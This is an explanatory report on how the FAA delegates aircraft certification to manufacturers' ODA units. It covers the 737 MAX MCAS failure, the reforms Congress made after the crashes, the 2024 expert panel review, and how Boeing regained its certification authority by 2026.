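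The FAA will not designate a company until it has approved the company's procedures manual, and the company unit that does the delegated work may perform only the functions listed there. The manual also covers how the company selects and trains unit members, what records it keeps and how it audits itself. The company may make some revisions on its own, but the FAA has to approve the rest before they take effect. Inspectors can compare the manual with what unit members do, so it protects well against improvised shortcuts. However, a unit member could follow every procedure and still accept a weak analysis, so the manual offers little protection against bad judgement.

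The company must also keep the unit separate from the managers whose job is to deliver the aircraft on time. The regulation requires the company to give unit members enough authority and to keep conflicting duties "or other interference" from affecting their work. Senior executives sign a memorandum promising that the company will use the same care and judgement as the FAA would. Under the 2013 order, the agency had to end the delegation if new executives refused to sign.

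The separation is limited. Unit members may have other company duties as long as these do not conflict with their work for the FAA. The administrator must report to someone senior enough to protect the unit, but that person is still a company executive. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the lead administrator of Boeing's unit at the time was the vice-president for safety, security and compliance at Boeing Commercial Airplanes. This senior post was separate from the management of the MAX programme, but its holder worked for the division that needed the aircraft to sell.

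Unit members have a duty to report undue pressure, but they may have to report it to the company that is applying it. The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) extended procedures meant to limit interference and to let unit members communicate freely with the agency. An Interference Review Team at the FAA now supports investigations. These measures should help an engineer whose manager makes an explicit threat. They will probably help less when a manager says nothing improper but moves hesitant engineers to other projects, because the engineers may have nothing definite to report.

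The FAA's last safeguard is to take back authority it has delegated. It can reserve more findings on a project for itself, or tell the company to remove a unit member, who must then stop acting for the FAA at once. It can also suspend the whole unit. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Webinar* (2025) reported 74 active ODA holders in July 2025 and one under suspension. Suspension is a credible threat against a small firm that modifies business jets. It is less credible against a large airliner manufacturer, because the FAA's own engineers would have to do the unit's work, and the FAA delegates because it has too few of them.

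### The case for delegating

The FAA's main argument for delegating is its workload, and the staffing figures support it. AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* reports that the agency had 4,086 aviation safety inspectors and 728 aviation safety engineers, after a year in which it lost more of both than it hired. It hoped to recruit 351 inspectors and 90 engineers in fiscal 2026, and to have 4,888 and 810 by 2035. Many of the inspectors oversee airlines, pilots and mechanics. If all 728 engineers only supervised ODA holders, there would be about ten for each company, but they also have to deal with unsafe conditions in service and with companies without an ODA.

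The FAA's *AVS Workforce Plan FY 2026* describes extra certification engineers and new expertise in industrial and systems engineering to strengthen the agency's oversight of delegation. But a few dozen more engineers would not greatly reduce its reliance on outsiders. A 2013 government report cited by Brookings found that people outside the FAA performed more than 90% of certification tasks. If the agency took back half of those, it would have more than five times as many tasks as before, though tasks vary in size.

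More money alone would not solve the problem either. Manufacturers pay more than the FAA, so the agency struggles to recruit and keep good engineers, and those it has cannot know a company's latches as well as people who have designed them for twenty years. FAA engineers have the advantage of seeing several companies' mistakes, but delegation can erode it because engineers who mostly supervise other people's reviews get less practice at reviewing. After enough years, they may find it hard to tell which findings the FAA should keep rather than delegate.

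Defenders of delegation can also point to the safety record. From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person on board. That run ended when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, which was not caused by the airliner's design. The record is good evidence that an industry can rely heavily on delegation and still be very safe, and it is a reason not to abolish delegation altogether.

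The US airline safety record is weak evidence that delegation makes aircraft safer. The FAA delegated throughout the period it covers, so there are no years without delegation to compare, and pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit. The record also leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, although the FAA had certified the aircraft and Boeing's unit had done much of the certification work.

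Direct measurements of how well the units perform are scarce and hard to interpret. In the FAA's scorecard of ODA holders for 2024, performance scores fell and findings of significant non-compliance rose. The agency changed its rating scale that year, which may explain some of the fall. FAA staff were also heavily involved in the companies' projects, so they may have found more problems because they were looking harder.

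### One signer, two masters

Critics object that unit members have a conflict of interest. They are supposed to judge a part as the FAA would, but the company decides their salary and promotion and can remove them from the unit. Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*, an overview by an American law firm, gives the usual reply that unit members ultimately answer to the FAA when they act on its behalf.

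The reply correctly describes the engineer's legal duty, but the objection is about incentives. A unit member who approves a weak latch will get into trouble only if the latch fails and investigators trace the failure to the approval, which may take years or never happen, while one who holds up a delivery will hear complaints from colleagues the same week.

Defenders of delegation argue more convincingly that a respected colleague who refuses to sign off may have more influence on the design team than a distant official would. Such refusals may well be common, but they leave no trace outside the company. The public hears only about the failures, and critics who judge the system by them will underestimate it.

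But the FAA can't see most of the refusals either. It has some direct evidence of pressure, including a 2016 survey of Boeing's staff, but a survey shows how people felt, not which findings changed as a result. The agency could learn more by requiring each unit to record every refusal and every finding that a member reversed after talking to management. If a unit had made thousands of findings and never refused one, or if its members reversed themselves mostly in the weeks before a delivery deadline, the oversight team would know which files to review.

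## How delegated certification missed the 737 MAX flaw

The certification of the 737 MAX is a well-documented failure of delegation. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157. On both flights, software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) kept pushing the nose down because a single sensor was giving a false reading. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017, and Boeing's own certification unit had approved much of the evidence.

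The fullest account comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which gathered about 600,000 pages of records and held some two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and parts of it argue a case against Boeing and the FAA, so the emails and dates it reproduces are better evidence than its characterizations of events. The report also quotes at length from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, and from the work of the Transportation Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog. When these three sources agree, they are often relying on the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

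### One sensor and a moving tail

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX needed larger engines, but the 737 sits low, and the previous model's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches. Engineers mounted the new engines higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. In a tight high-speed turn that is part of FAA testing, pilots felt the control column go slack, although the rules require smooth resistance. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, found they did not solve the problem, and turned to software.

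When the angle of attack became too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots normally raise and lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabiliser. The stabiliser is more powerful, so if it tilts far enough, a pilot cannot raise the nose even by pulling back on the column with full strength.

Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, the software had no second reading to check it against and pushed the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could move the stabiliser back, but MCAS would then start again, as it did more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. To stop it for good, they had to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had worked this out on the same aircraft's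 previous flight, and the crew landed safely.

These sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges hit them. Bloomberg, cited in the House report, counted at least 140 cases of sensor damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s. Boeing had already fitted a safer version of MCAS to an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the column.

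### The first hazard rating

Engineers rate each way a system can go wrong by its effect, from minor to catastrophic. Under FAA guidance, no single component's failure should cause a catastrophe, so rating an unwanted MCAS activation as catastrophic would have ruled out relying on one sensor. In its hazard assessment, Boeing rated such an activation lower, at a level that did not require a second sensor.

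The rating depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing expected a crew to notice the nose dropping and correct it in about four seconds, as federal guidance also assumes. But in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". From July 2015 Boeing's requirements document for MCAS described four seconds as typical and said that after a delay of more than ten seconds the pilot could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. Boeing repeated this in six versions of the document up to 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing ever told the FAA, and no rule required it to.

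One slow reaction does not show that most crews are slow, but it was a good reason to test ordinary pilots, who are probably less alert to trouble on a routine departure than a test pilot is in a simulator. A whistleblower later ran a rough test of this kind and described it to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. Three crews, in a simulator for the older 737 without MCAS, took seven, nine and eleven seconds to recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself, all well over four seconds. All three recovered the aircraft, but they needed between 49 and 62 seconds to finish correcting the problem. Three crews are too few to establish an average.

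An email from June 2013 warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees agreed that year to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser. They asked one of Boeing's unit members, whom the documents call authorised representatives, whether this was acceptable, and the unit member agreed.

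Boeing disputes the committee's account of this decision, saying it told the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines about MCAS by name over many years, and sometimes called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS and that the software was technically part of the speed trim system. The email is still strong evidence of motive, because it gives the reason for the wording. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had firm orders for 200 and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

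### More authority for the software

MCAS originally worked only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly when it approached a stall at low speed. On March 30, Boeing's managers approved a version of MCAS that worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. An aircraft can approach a stall in slow, level flight without any unusual force, so the turning-force condition could no longer serve as a check at low speed, and only the angle-of-attack sensor remained. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots corrected it, so the total movement could exceed 2.5 degrees.

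The change undermined the assumptions behind the first hazard rating, but Boeing did not reassess the system or analyse how a sensor failure would now affect it. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change. He later told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on his engineers' advice.

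About three hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA asking to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Boeing argued that the software operated only far outside normal flying conditions, but the newly approved change had made that description much less accurate. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the change. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it. In a January 2021 agreement that deferred criminal prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

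### Who at the FAA knew

The FAA's test pilots knew about the extension. They flew the MAX to check its handling, and the change affected tests they took part in. Boeing relies on this when it says it told the agency about the wider operating range "on numerous occasions". But the test pilots did not pass the information to the two other FAA offices that needed it.

Two FAA offices learned only after the Lion Air crash that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. One was the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides what training pilots need and had agreed to take MCAS out of the manual. The other oversees Boeing's certification unit and decides which findings the FAA makes itself. Boeing should have updated the certification plans that the oversight office worked from, but the Joint Authorities panel found that the plans and some of the supporting safety documents did not describe the low-speed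 version.

The panel judged that even a careful reader of Boeing's documents would not have learned the key facts about MCAS, including which signals it used and how far it could move the stabiliser. It believed that if the FAA's engineers had understood the software, they would probably have opened an issue paper, a formal record of a novel or disputed question. That would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on the MAX, none specifically about MCAS. The panel was judging with hindsight, after two crashes, but it was right that the question was obvious to anybody who knew the design.

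### When the FAA handed over the analyses

The FAA originally kept the right documents. Two certification plans covered MCAS, one for the stabiliser and one for the flight computer. In April 2015 the agency delegated several of the stabiliser documents to Boeing's unit but kept the safety analysis. It also kept the flight computer's safety analysis.

Boeing submitted a new version of the stabiliser analysis in November 2016. The FAA accepted it in December and delegated its approval to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 the agency rejected a version of the flight computer analysis because some information needed correcting, and in the same reply delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA certified the MAX two months later.

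The FAA therefore kept both analyses while MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, and delegated them to Boeing after the company had raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The increase was a reason for the FAA to keep them, but its oversight office did not know about it. To that office, the late handover may have looked like routine paperwork on an almost finished project.

### What unit members knew and did not pass on

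People inside Boeing's unit saw several parts of the problem. In December 2015 a unit member asked colleagues by email, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures"? The aircraft still entered service with this flaw, as MCAS relied on one sensor.

The same engineer raised a related concern in June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser. Another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Someone else wrote that the repeated activations were not a safety matter, although a pilot could fight the software and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. A meeting on June 22 concluded that the behaviour broke no real requirement. Boeing made minor adjustments, and nobody told the FAA about the concerns.

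Boeing says a group of technical experts and pilots considered a faulty sensor and repeated activation, and decided that crews could manage with well-known procedures. The emails partly support this, because the participants seem to have believed what they wrote. But their confidence rested on an assumption about pilots that the 2012 simulator test had called into question. At least four unit members knew about that test and did not report it to the FAA.

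After certification, a unit member also accepted a plan to wait until 2020 to fix a known defect. The MAX was supposed to have an alert that warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, because a software error had tied it to an optional display. Boeing went on delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or the airlines, and had delivered about 200 with the fault by the time of the Lion Air crash. The FAA later said that safety rules did not require the alert, but that every aircraft had to have a working one because it was part of the approved design. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, though it might have helped a crew understand what was wrong.

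The committee concedes that unit members did not always break FAA rules by staying silent. They had no general duty to report concerns. According to the Joint Authorities panel, Boeing's procedures let them contact the oversight office only with technical questions, to understand a documented method of showing compliance. A unit member whose colleagues had answered a question, even wrongly, had no obvious reason to take it further.

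### The 2016 survey

In November 2016, a few months before certification, Boeing surveyed its unit members about undue pressure. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Of the respondents, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. Two senior managers on the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew about the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

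The percentages cover only the people who answered, not all of Boeing's roughly 1,500 unit members. If 500 had replied, for example, 39% would be 195 people. That would be 13% of the unit if everyone who felt pressure replied, but the total would be close to 600 people if pressure was equally common among those who did not reply. The survey could overstate or understate the pressure, since people with a grievance are keener to answer, and people who fear their managers may avoid a company-run survey.

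The House report sometimes describes unit members as having experienced undue pressure and sometimes as having perceived "potential" undue pressure, which is a weaker claim. The survey covered Boeing's unit as a whole, so it cannot show that anybody pressed a unit member to approve MCAS. But it is good evidence that pressure was common enough to warrant FAA scrutiny while the agency was delegating the MCAS analyses to the same unit.

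### What the delegation percentages count

The percentages people often use to summarise the case measure different things. Department of Transportation OIG (2020) compiled a factual timeline of the certification and made no recommendations. The House committee took its main figures from that report.

| Figure | What it counts | Whose certification work |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 28 of 87 certification plans that the FAA delegated to Boeing in 2013 | The 737 MAX |
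| About 40% | Certification plans whose acceptance the FAA initially delegated, according to the Joint Authorities panel | The 737 MAX |
| 87% | 79 of 91 certification plans that the FAA had delegated by November 2016 | The 737 MAX |
| More than 90% | Certification tasks that people outside the FAA performed, according to a 2013 government report | The whole industry |
| About 94% | Certification activities that manufacturers approved for their own aircraft in 2018 | Four American manufacturers together |

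The common figure of 96%, sometimes presented as the share of the MAX's parts that Boeing approved for itself, is much closer to the yearly totals for the industry than to the Inspector General's count for the MAX. The FAA still held 12 of the MAX's 91 certification plans in November 2016, and at 96% it would have held only about four. None of these percentages counts parts. A single certification plan may cover a whole system, such as the flight controls, and include many findings and documents.

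The 87% is only a rough measure of how much the FAA delegated. The House report calls the 91 items tasks, activities and plans in different places, and counting them gives a plan for cabin fittings the same weight as one for the stabiliser. The FAA could also keep responsibility for a document within a plan it had otherwise delegated, as it did with the stabiliser analysis until December 2016. The main documents on MCAS were in only two of the plans, both of which covered the flight controls in general. If the FAA had kept the safety analyses in those two and delegated all the other plans, the percentage would have been higher, but the public would probably have been safer.

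The rise from 32% to 87% means that, while the design was changing, the FAA gave up most of what it had first intended to review. The Joint Authorities panel noted that the FAA did not seem to delegate the acceptance of certification plans widely to other companies.

### A process that Boeing and the FAA followed

In its second report, an audit published in February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had "followed the established certification process". Many accounts of the MAX leave this out. The finding is highly credible because the office was auditing the FAA and had no reason to protect Boeing. The FAA's own draft review after the Lion Air crash also found no breaches of the rules, though it did find gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS.

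The flaw seems to have got through because the rules permitted it, rather than because somebody skipped a step. The rules allowed the FAA to delegate the safety analyses late in the project, Boeing to keep the simulator result to itself, and unit members to settle their doubts with colleagues. Strict enforcement of the same rules would probably have produced the same aircraft. The House committee, which is far harsher in tone, also concludes that the certification system was at fault, because two aircraft of a compliant design crashed.

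The finding does not clear Boeing of everything. Boeing later admitted that its pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists, and a company can follow a process while giving misleading answers within it. The faulty alert also did not match the approved design, but this was discovered after certification.

The Inspector General's audit also found that FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an old model, and that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The structure of Boeing's unit, it found, did not ensure that its members were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

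### Four explanations

Boeing's conflict of interest explains well why the company presented MCAS as a small change. Boeing had a great deal of money at stake in keeping the software out of pilot training, and the 2013 email shows employees choosing their words for that reason, with a unit member's agreement. The conflict explains the behaviour of individual unit members less well. In the emails from 2015 and 2016, an engineer raises doubts freely and colleagues answer with technical arguments, some of them mistaken, and not with threats. It is plausible that the conflict made everyone readier to accept a reassuring answer, but this is hard to distinguish from ordinary overconfidence, which also occurs where nobody has a financial interest.

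The record most directly supports the explanation that information was lost. Several people each knew one of the important facts: the single sensor, the test pilot's slow reaction, the greater stabiliser movement, and the request to drop MCAS from the manual. Nobody with the power to stop certification knew all of them. Boeing's incentives explain some of this, but not why the FAA's test pilots and its other offices didn't tell each other about the change. Those offices had no financial reason to withhold it. In a February 2016 email, a unit member complained that some Boeing groups gave the FAA detailed test plans and others gave none, and wrote, "There is no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting".

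The FAA seems to have been short of time and attention more than of people able to understand the MAX's central flaw. The flaw did not take rare expertise to understand, since a Boeing engineer described it in one line of an email. The Joint Authorities panel counted 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing oversight office, only six of them senior, for about 1,500 unit members. Two technical staff covered each Boeing programme, and some were new. The panel said only that staffing "may not be sufficient". The shortage may also be why the agency handed over the safety analyses, though this is not established. Senate staff add that some inspectors on the board that evaluated the MAX, which sets pilot training, had too little training themselves.

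FAA managers overruled their engineers on the MAX, but over a different part. FAA specialists objected that fragments from a broken engine could cut the cable that controls the rudder, and an expert panel agreed in January 2017 that the design did not meet the minimum level of safety. Management accepted the design even though at least 18 FAA officials had recommended against it. In 2019 managers also took one week to reverse the Boeing oversight office's refusal to let the company remove lightning protection from the wings of the 787.

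These cases are serious evidence that the FAA's management deferred to Boeing, but weak evidence about MCAS, because the engineers who might have objected did not know enough about it. The deference may have done indirect damage. In an FAA staff survey that ended in early 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of staff across the wider safety organisation took part, so the true share is uncertain. Senate staff describe the same closeness between FAA managers and the companies they oversee, but say it is impossible to determine how much it contributed to the MAX's certification. They drew on information from 57 whistleblowers on many subjects and say the MAX was not their focus.

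### What an outside assessor would have changed

If the FAA had required Boeing to hire an engineering firm with no other Boeing business to review the MCAS safety analyses, the reviewers would not have depended on Boeing for promotion or had a stake in the Southwest contract. This would have removed much of the conflict of interest for the people who signed the analyses, but not for the Boeing engineers who wrote them. If Boeing had chosen and paid the firm, the reviewers would still have had some conflict of interest.

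An outside firm would have done little about lost information without unusual access. The FAA was itself outside Boeing and could legally demand any document, but it missed the flaw. Its draft review concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from Boeing's safety assessment alone. To do better than the FAA, the firm would have needed the simulator results, notice of every software change, and permission to talk privately with the unit member who asked about the sensor in 2015.

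Independent assessment could have brought more expertise to the certification or less. A specialist firm might have paid better than the FAA and assigned more experienced people. But few engineers outside Boeing knew the 737's flight controls well, and the unit members who did know them found the weakness before anyone else. Outside assessors could have drawn on that knowledge if the unit members had stayed in place and reported to them directly.

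An outside firm could not have prevented FAA managers from overruling their own engineers, as they did over the rudder cable. Managers could also have ignored the firm's refusal to approve a design if it had been only advice, though a published objection would have been harder to ignore than an internal one. They could not have set aside a binding refusal, but the firm would then have been exercising the regulator's power.

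Of the four problems, an outside assessor would have reduced the conflict of interest most reliably. The problem that best explains the missed flaw depended mainly on access, and a change to the delegation rules could have dealt with part of it without an outside assessor. If every increase in software's power over the flight controls had triggered a new hazard rating and sent the analysis back to the FAA, the March 2016 change would have reached an FAA engineer. That engineer would still have had to ask how many sensors MCAS used, because Boeing's documents did not make this clear.

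## What changed in FAA delegation after the crashes

Congress kept delegation after the 737 MAX crashes but changed its terms. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on December 27, 2020, about a month after the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a briefing for Congress, describes a shift from streamlining certification to supervising it. The Act repealed the 2018 requirement that the FAA fully delegate the functions listed in a company's manual. It also authorised $27 million a year for three years for the FAA to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors and other specialists.

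### Who may sign, and whom they may talk to

Since January 2022, a company that designs aircraft or engines has needed the FAA's approval for each new member of its delegated certification unit. Section 44741 of the U.S. Code gives the agency 30 days to decide. Candidates need technical skill, knowledge of the rules, good moral character and no recent record of serious enforcement action. The FAA can withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason, and it may not delegate these approvals back to the company. A company with good internal controls can put a candidate to work while the FAA decides, but if the agency rejects the candidate, it must review every decision that person made.

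The FAA's power to turn down a weak engineer is a useful check on competence. It does less for independence, because the company still proposes the names and the FAA can't appoint a stubborn engineer whom the company would rather leave out.

For makers of airliners and their engines, the FAA must also assign advisors to the unit members who make findings. The advisors keep in regular contact with them and monitor their work, which restores part of the relationship that individual designees used to have with the agency. Under section 44736 of the U.S. Code, neither the FAA nor the company may stop unit members and FAA staff from talking to each other. Boeing's procedures used to restrict such contact. The engineer who asked colleagues in 2015 about a single sensor failure could now ask an FAA advisor the same question, though the law does not require anyone to do so.

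### Pressure and disclosure

The Act made it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, and supervisors who do so can be personally liable for a civil penalty. Interference means "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, that a reasonable person would take as an attempt to influence the member improperly. It also includes giving the member other duties that conflict with the FAA work. Unit members must report interference to an office in their own company, which investigates and passes the report to the FAA. In 2024 Congress added annual ethics training for unit members, according to a later text of the U.S. Code.

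The Act's disclosure duties cover much of what the FAA did not know about MCAS. Under section 44704(e) of the U.S. Code, a company seeking approval of an airliner must tell the FAA about any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew, including how that system can fail. The flight manual must also describe the system. The company must disclose any failure that it expects, or has concluded, would be hazardous or catastrophic, and any handling problem that it needs software to correct. It must also report any later discovery or design change that materially alters what it told the FAA. These disclosure duties apply even where the FAA has delegated the findings.

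Boeing would therefore have had to report the March 2016 extension of MCAS. Whether it would have had to report the 2012 simulator test is less clear, because its lawyers could argue that one test pilot's opinion was not something the company had "concluded".

A knowing violation can cost the company up to $1 million. Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million under its agreement with Southwest, so a single fine would have been a poor deterrent. The penalties for individuals may matter more. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement on these subjects for the company can be fined, and the FAA must revoke their airline pilot certificate if they have one.

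The Act also dealt with disputes inside the FAA, like the one over the MAX's rudder cable. An FAA engineer who thinks a certification decision is wrong can appeal, and the head of aviation safety must answer in writing. If officials handling the appeal talk privately with the company, they must disclose the conversation in the public record. Senior managers still make the final decision, and no court can review it.

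### The limit on delegating critical features

The most direct limit applies to critical system design features. The Act defines these as features, including novel or unusual ones, whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, either alone or in combination with other failures. Under section 44702(d) of the U.S. Code, the FAA may not delegate a finding on such a feature, or the review of its safety assessment, until the agency has validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Routine tasks are exempt.

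Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a neural network to find the runway and steer an airliner towards it in fog. The feature is critical because a wrong output could make the aircraft hit the ground. The manufacturer assumes that pilots will notice if the aircraft drifts off line and take over within four seconds. The FAA would have to validate that assumption, perhaps by testing ordinary crews in a simulator, before a unit member could review the safety assessment. Nobody did this for MCAS before the crashes.

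The limit would be less useful against typical neural network errors. Once the FAA had accepted the assumption about pilots, it could delegate everything else, including the judgement that the training pictures cover enough airports and kinds of fog. A system designed to land without help from pilots would rest on few assumptions about them, so the manufacturer could meet the condition more easily, even though nobody would be there to correct a mistake. The FAA has promised to be directly involved in AI projects, but this is only a policy, which the agency can change without asking Congress.

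A runway detector that only draws an outline on a screen is harder to classify. A wrong outline might do little harm alone, but it could be disastrous if the satellite navigation had also failed. The FAA could cite the words "in combination with other failures" to treat the detector as critical, and the manufacturer would have reason to argue that such a combination is too unlikely to count.

Disclosure is also harder for a learned component. A manufacturer can list the ways a sensor fails, but for a network it can report only the errors its tests have found. Because the penalty applies to knowing violations, a company that tests less has less to disclose, so the FAA would need to specify the tests as well as ask for the results. Retraining can change the network's behaviour anywhere, and the Act does not define a material change, so the safest reading is that every retrained version needs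 a new disclosure.

The FAA must also check at several milestones during certification whether changes have made a system novel. This could catch a change like the 2016 extension of MCAS, though the FAA might not examine a change made just after one milestone until the next.

### What the expert panel found at Boeing

The Act required the FAA to convene a panel within 30 days to review companies that both design and build airliners under ODA, which in practice meant Boeing. The FAA appointed the members in January 2023, about two years late, according to its *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* page.

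Congress had set the mix of the 24 members. Six came from unions, including those of Boeing's engineers and assembly workers, and five from the FAA. Airlines had four seats, as did other companies with ODA units. Two members came from NASA, and the other three were two independent engineers and a lawyer. No member represented Boeing's management. One FAA member managed the agency's Boeing certification office and was therefore helping to review a system that the office supervised. A recommendation needed 18 votes, but a finding needed only ten, so the report could include findings without majority support.

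The panel published its report in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and the results of seven surveys run by Boeing and the unions. They also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with FAA staff and Boeing employees, ranging at Boeing from line workers to a board member. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The report has 27 findings but very few counts, partly because confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary material out of it. It is good evidence that certain problems existed but gives little indication of how common they were.

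The panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture, the habits that determine whether people raise problems and others act on them. Boeing had a confidential reporting system, Speak Up, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. A manager with power over someone's pay could also end up investigating that person's report. Boeing had tied executives' bonuses partly to safety, but the panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of the annual award for 2022.

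The panel thought Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against unit members in 2021, when it separated the unit's administration from its design engineers and business divisions. But the panel found that opportunities remained, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings, which help decide who loses work when the company cuts back. Some engineers in the unit had hardly met their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Interviewees described managers treating them differently, and unrequested changes of assignment, after concerns about interference arose. Much of this would be difficult to prove as "blatant or egregious" behaviour. The panel asked for figures showing whether Boeing's protections worked, but the company supplied none.

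The panel also criticised the FAA, whose staff described cases in which managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the oversight team and unit members without consulting them. It objected that FAA staff sometimes asked unit members for information outside their delegated work, such as problems with suppliers, and recommended that the FAA stop pressing for this. Stopping would spare unit members an awkward position, but it could also close an informal way for the agency to learn what a company has left out of its documents.

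The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA agreed with all of them in September 2024, in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

### A sound design with four bolts missing

In January 2024, the month before the panel reported, a door plug, which fills an exit opening the airline does not use, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Walsh reports in *FAA Extends Boeing's Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* that four critical bolts were missing. Factory workers had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets, then closed it without putting the bolts back.

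The approved design included the bolts, so the plug would have come off even if the people who signed for the design had made no mistakes. The MCAS flaw, by contrast, was in the approved design itself.

The FAA issued this aircraft's airworthiness certificate itself, having taken over that job from Boeing for all new MAX aircraft in 2019. Its staff had no stake in the delivery, yet they passed the aircraft with four bolts missing from its door plug. The cabin lining probably hid the plug by the time of the final check. The mistake was easy to see only while the plug was open, so an independent final check could not make up for the lack of an inspector at that point.

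### How Boeing got its authority back

The FAA (2026) and Senator Maria Cantwell's letter to the agency (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025) outline how Boeing lost and regained authority.

| Date | Decision or event | Who issued certificates for new aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The FAA stops Boeing issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX | FAA for the MAX, Boeing for the 787 |
| 2022 | The FAA does the same for the 787 because of production problems | FAA for both |
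| May 31, 2022 | The FAA renews Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the standard five | FAA for both |
| August 2023 | FAA oversight officials ask their superiors to return the authority | FAA for both |
| January 2024 | The door plug blows out before senior officials have approved the request | FAA for both |
| May 2025 | The FAA renews the ODA for three more years from June 1 | FAA for both |
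| September 29, 2025 | Boeing and the FAA begin alternating weeks for some aircraft | Shared |
| July 20, 2026 | The FAA returns the authority for all MAX and 787 aircraft | Boeing |

The FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to certify finished aircraft, although the MAX had crashed because of its design. Boeing kept its ODA throughout, and its unit could still make findings about designs within the limits Congress set in 2020.

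The FAA official who signed the 2022 renewal expected Boeing to show improvement within three years in areas including interference, independence and self-audits. In April 2025, Cantwell asked the agency whether Boeing had met those conditions. The FAA renewed the ODA the next month and, according to Walsh, reported improvement in most of the areas it had reviewed.

The Transportation Department's Inspector General had already criticised how the FAA handled the August 2023 request. DOT OIG (2024), an audit of FAA oversight of Boeing's factories, found that the agency had no criteria for returning the authority and that its managers made the request without knowing about open investigations into undue pressure at Boeing. The FAA was also slow to resolve allegations of undue pressure and had not made Boeing describe them in enough detail. Boeing had reported 34 such allegations, according to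 Cantwell's letter.

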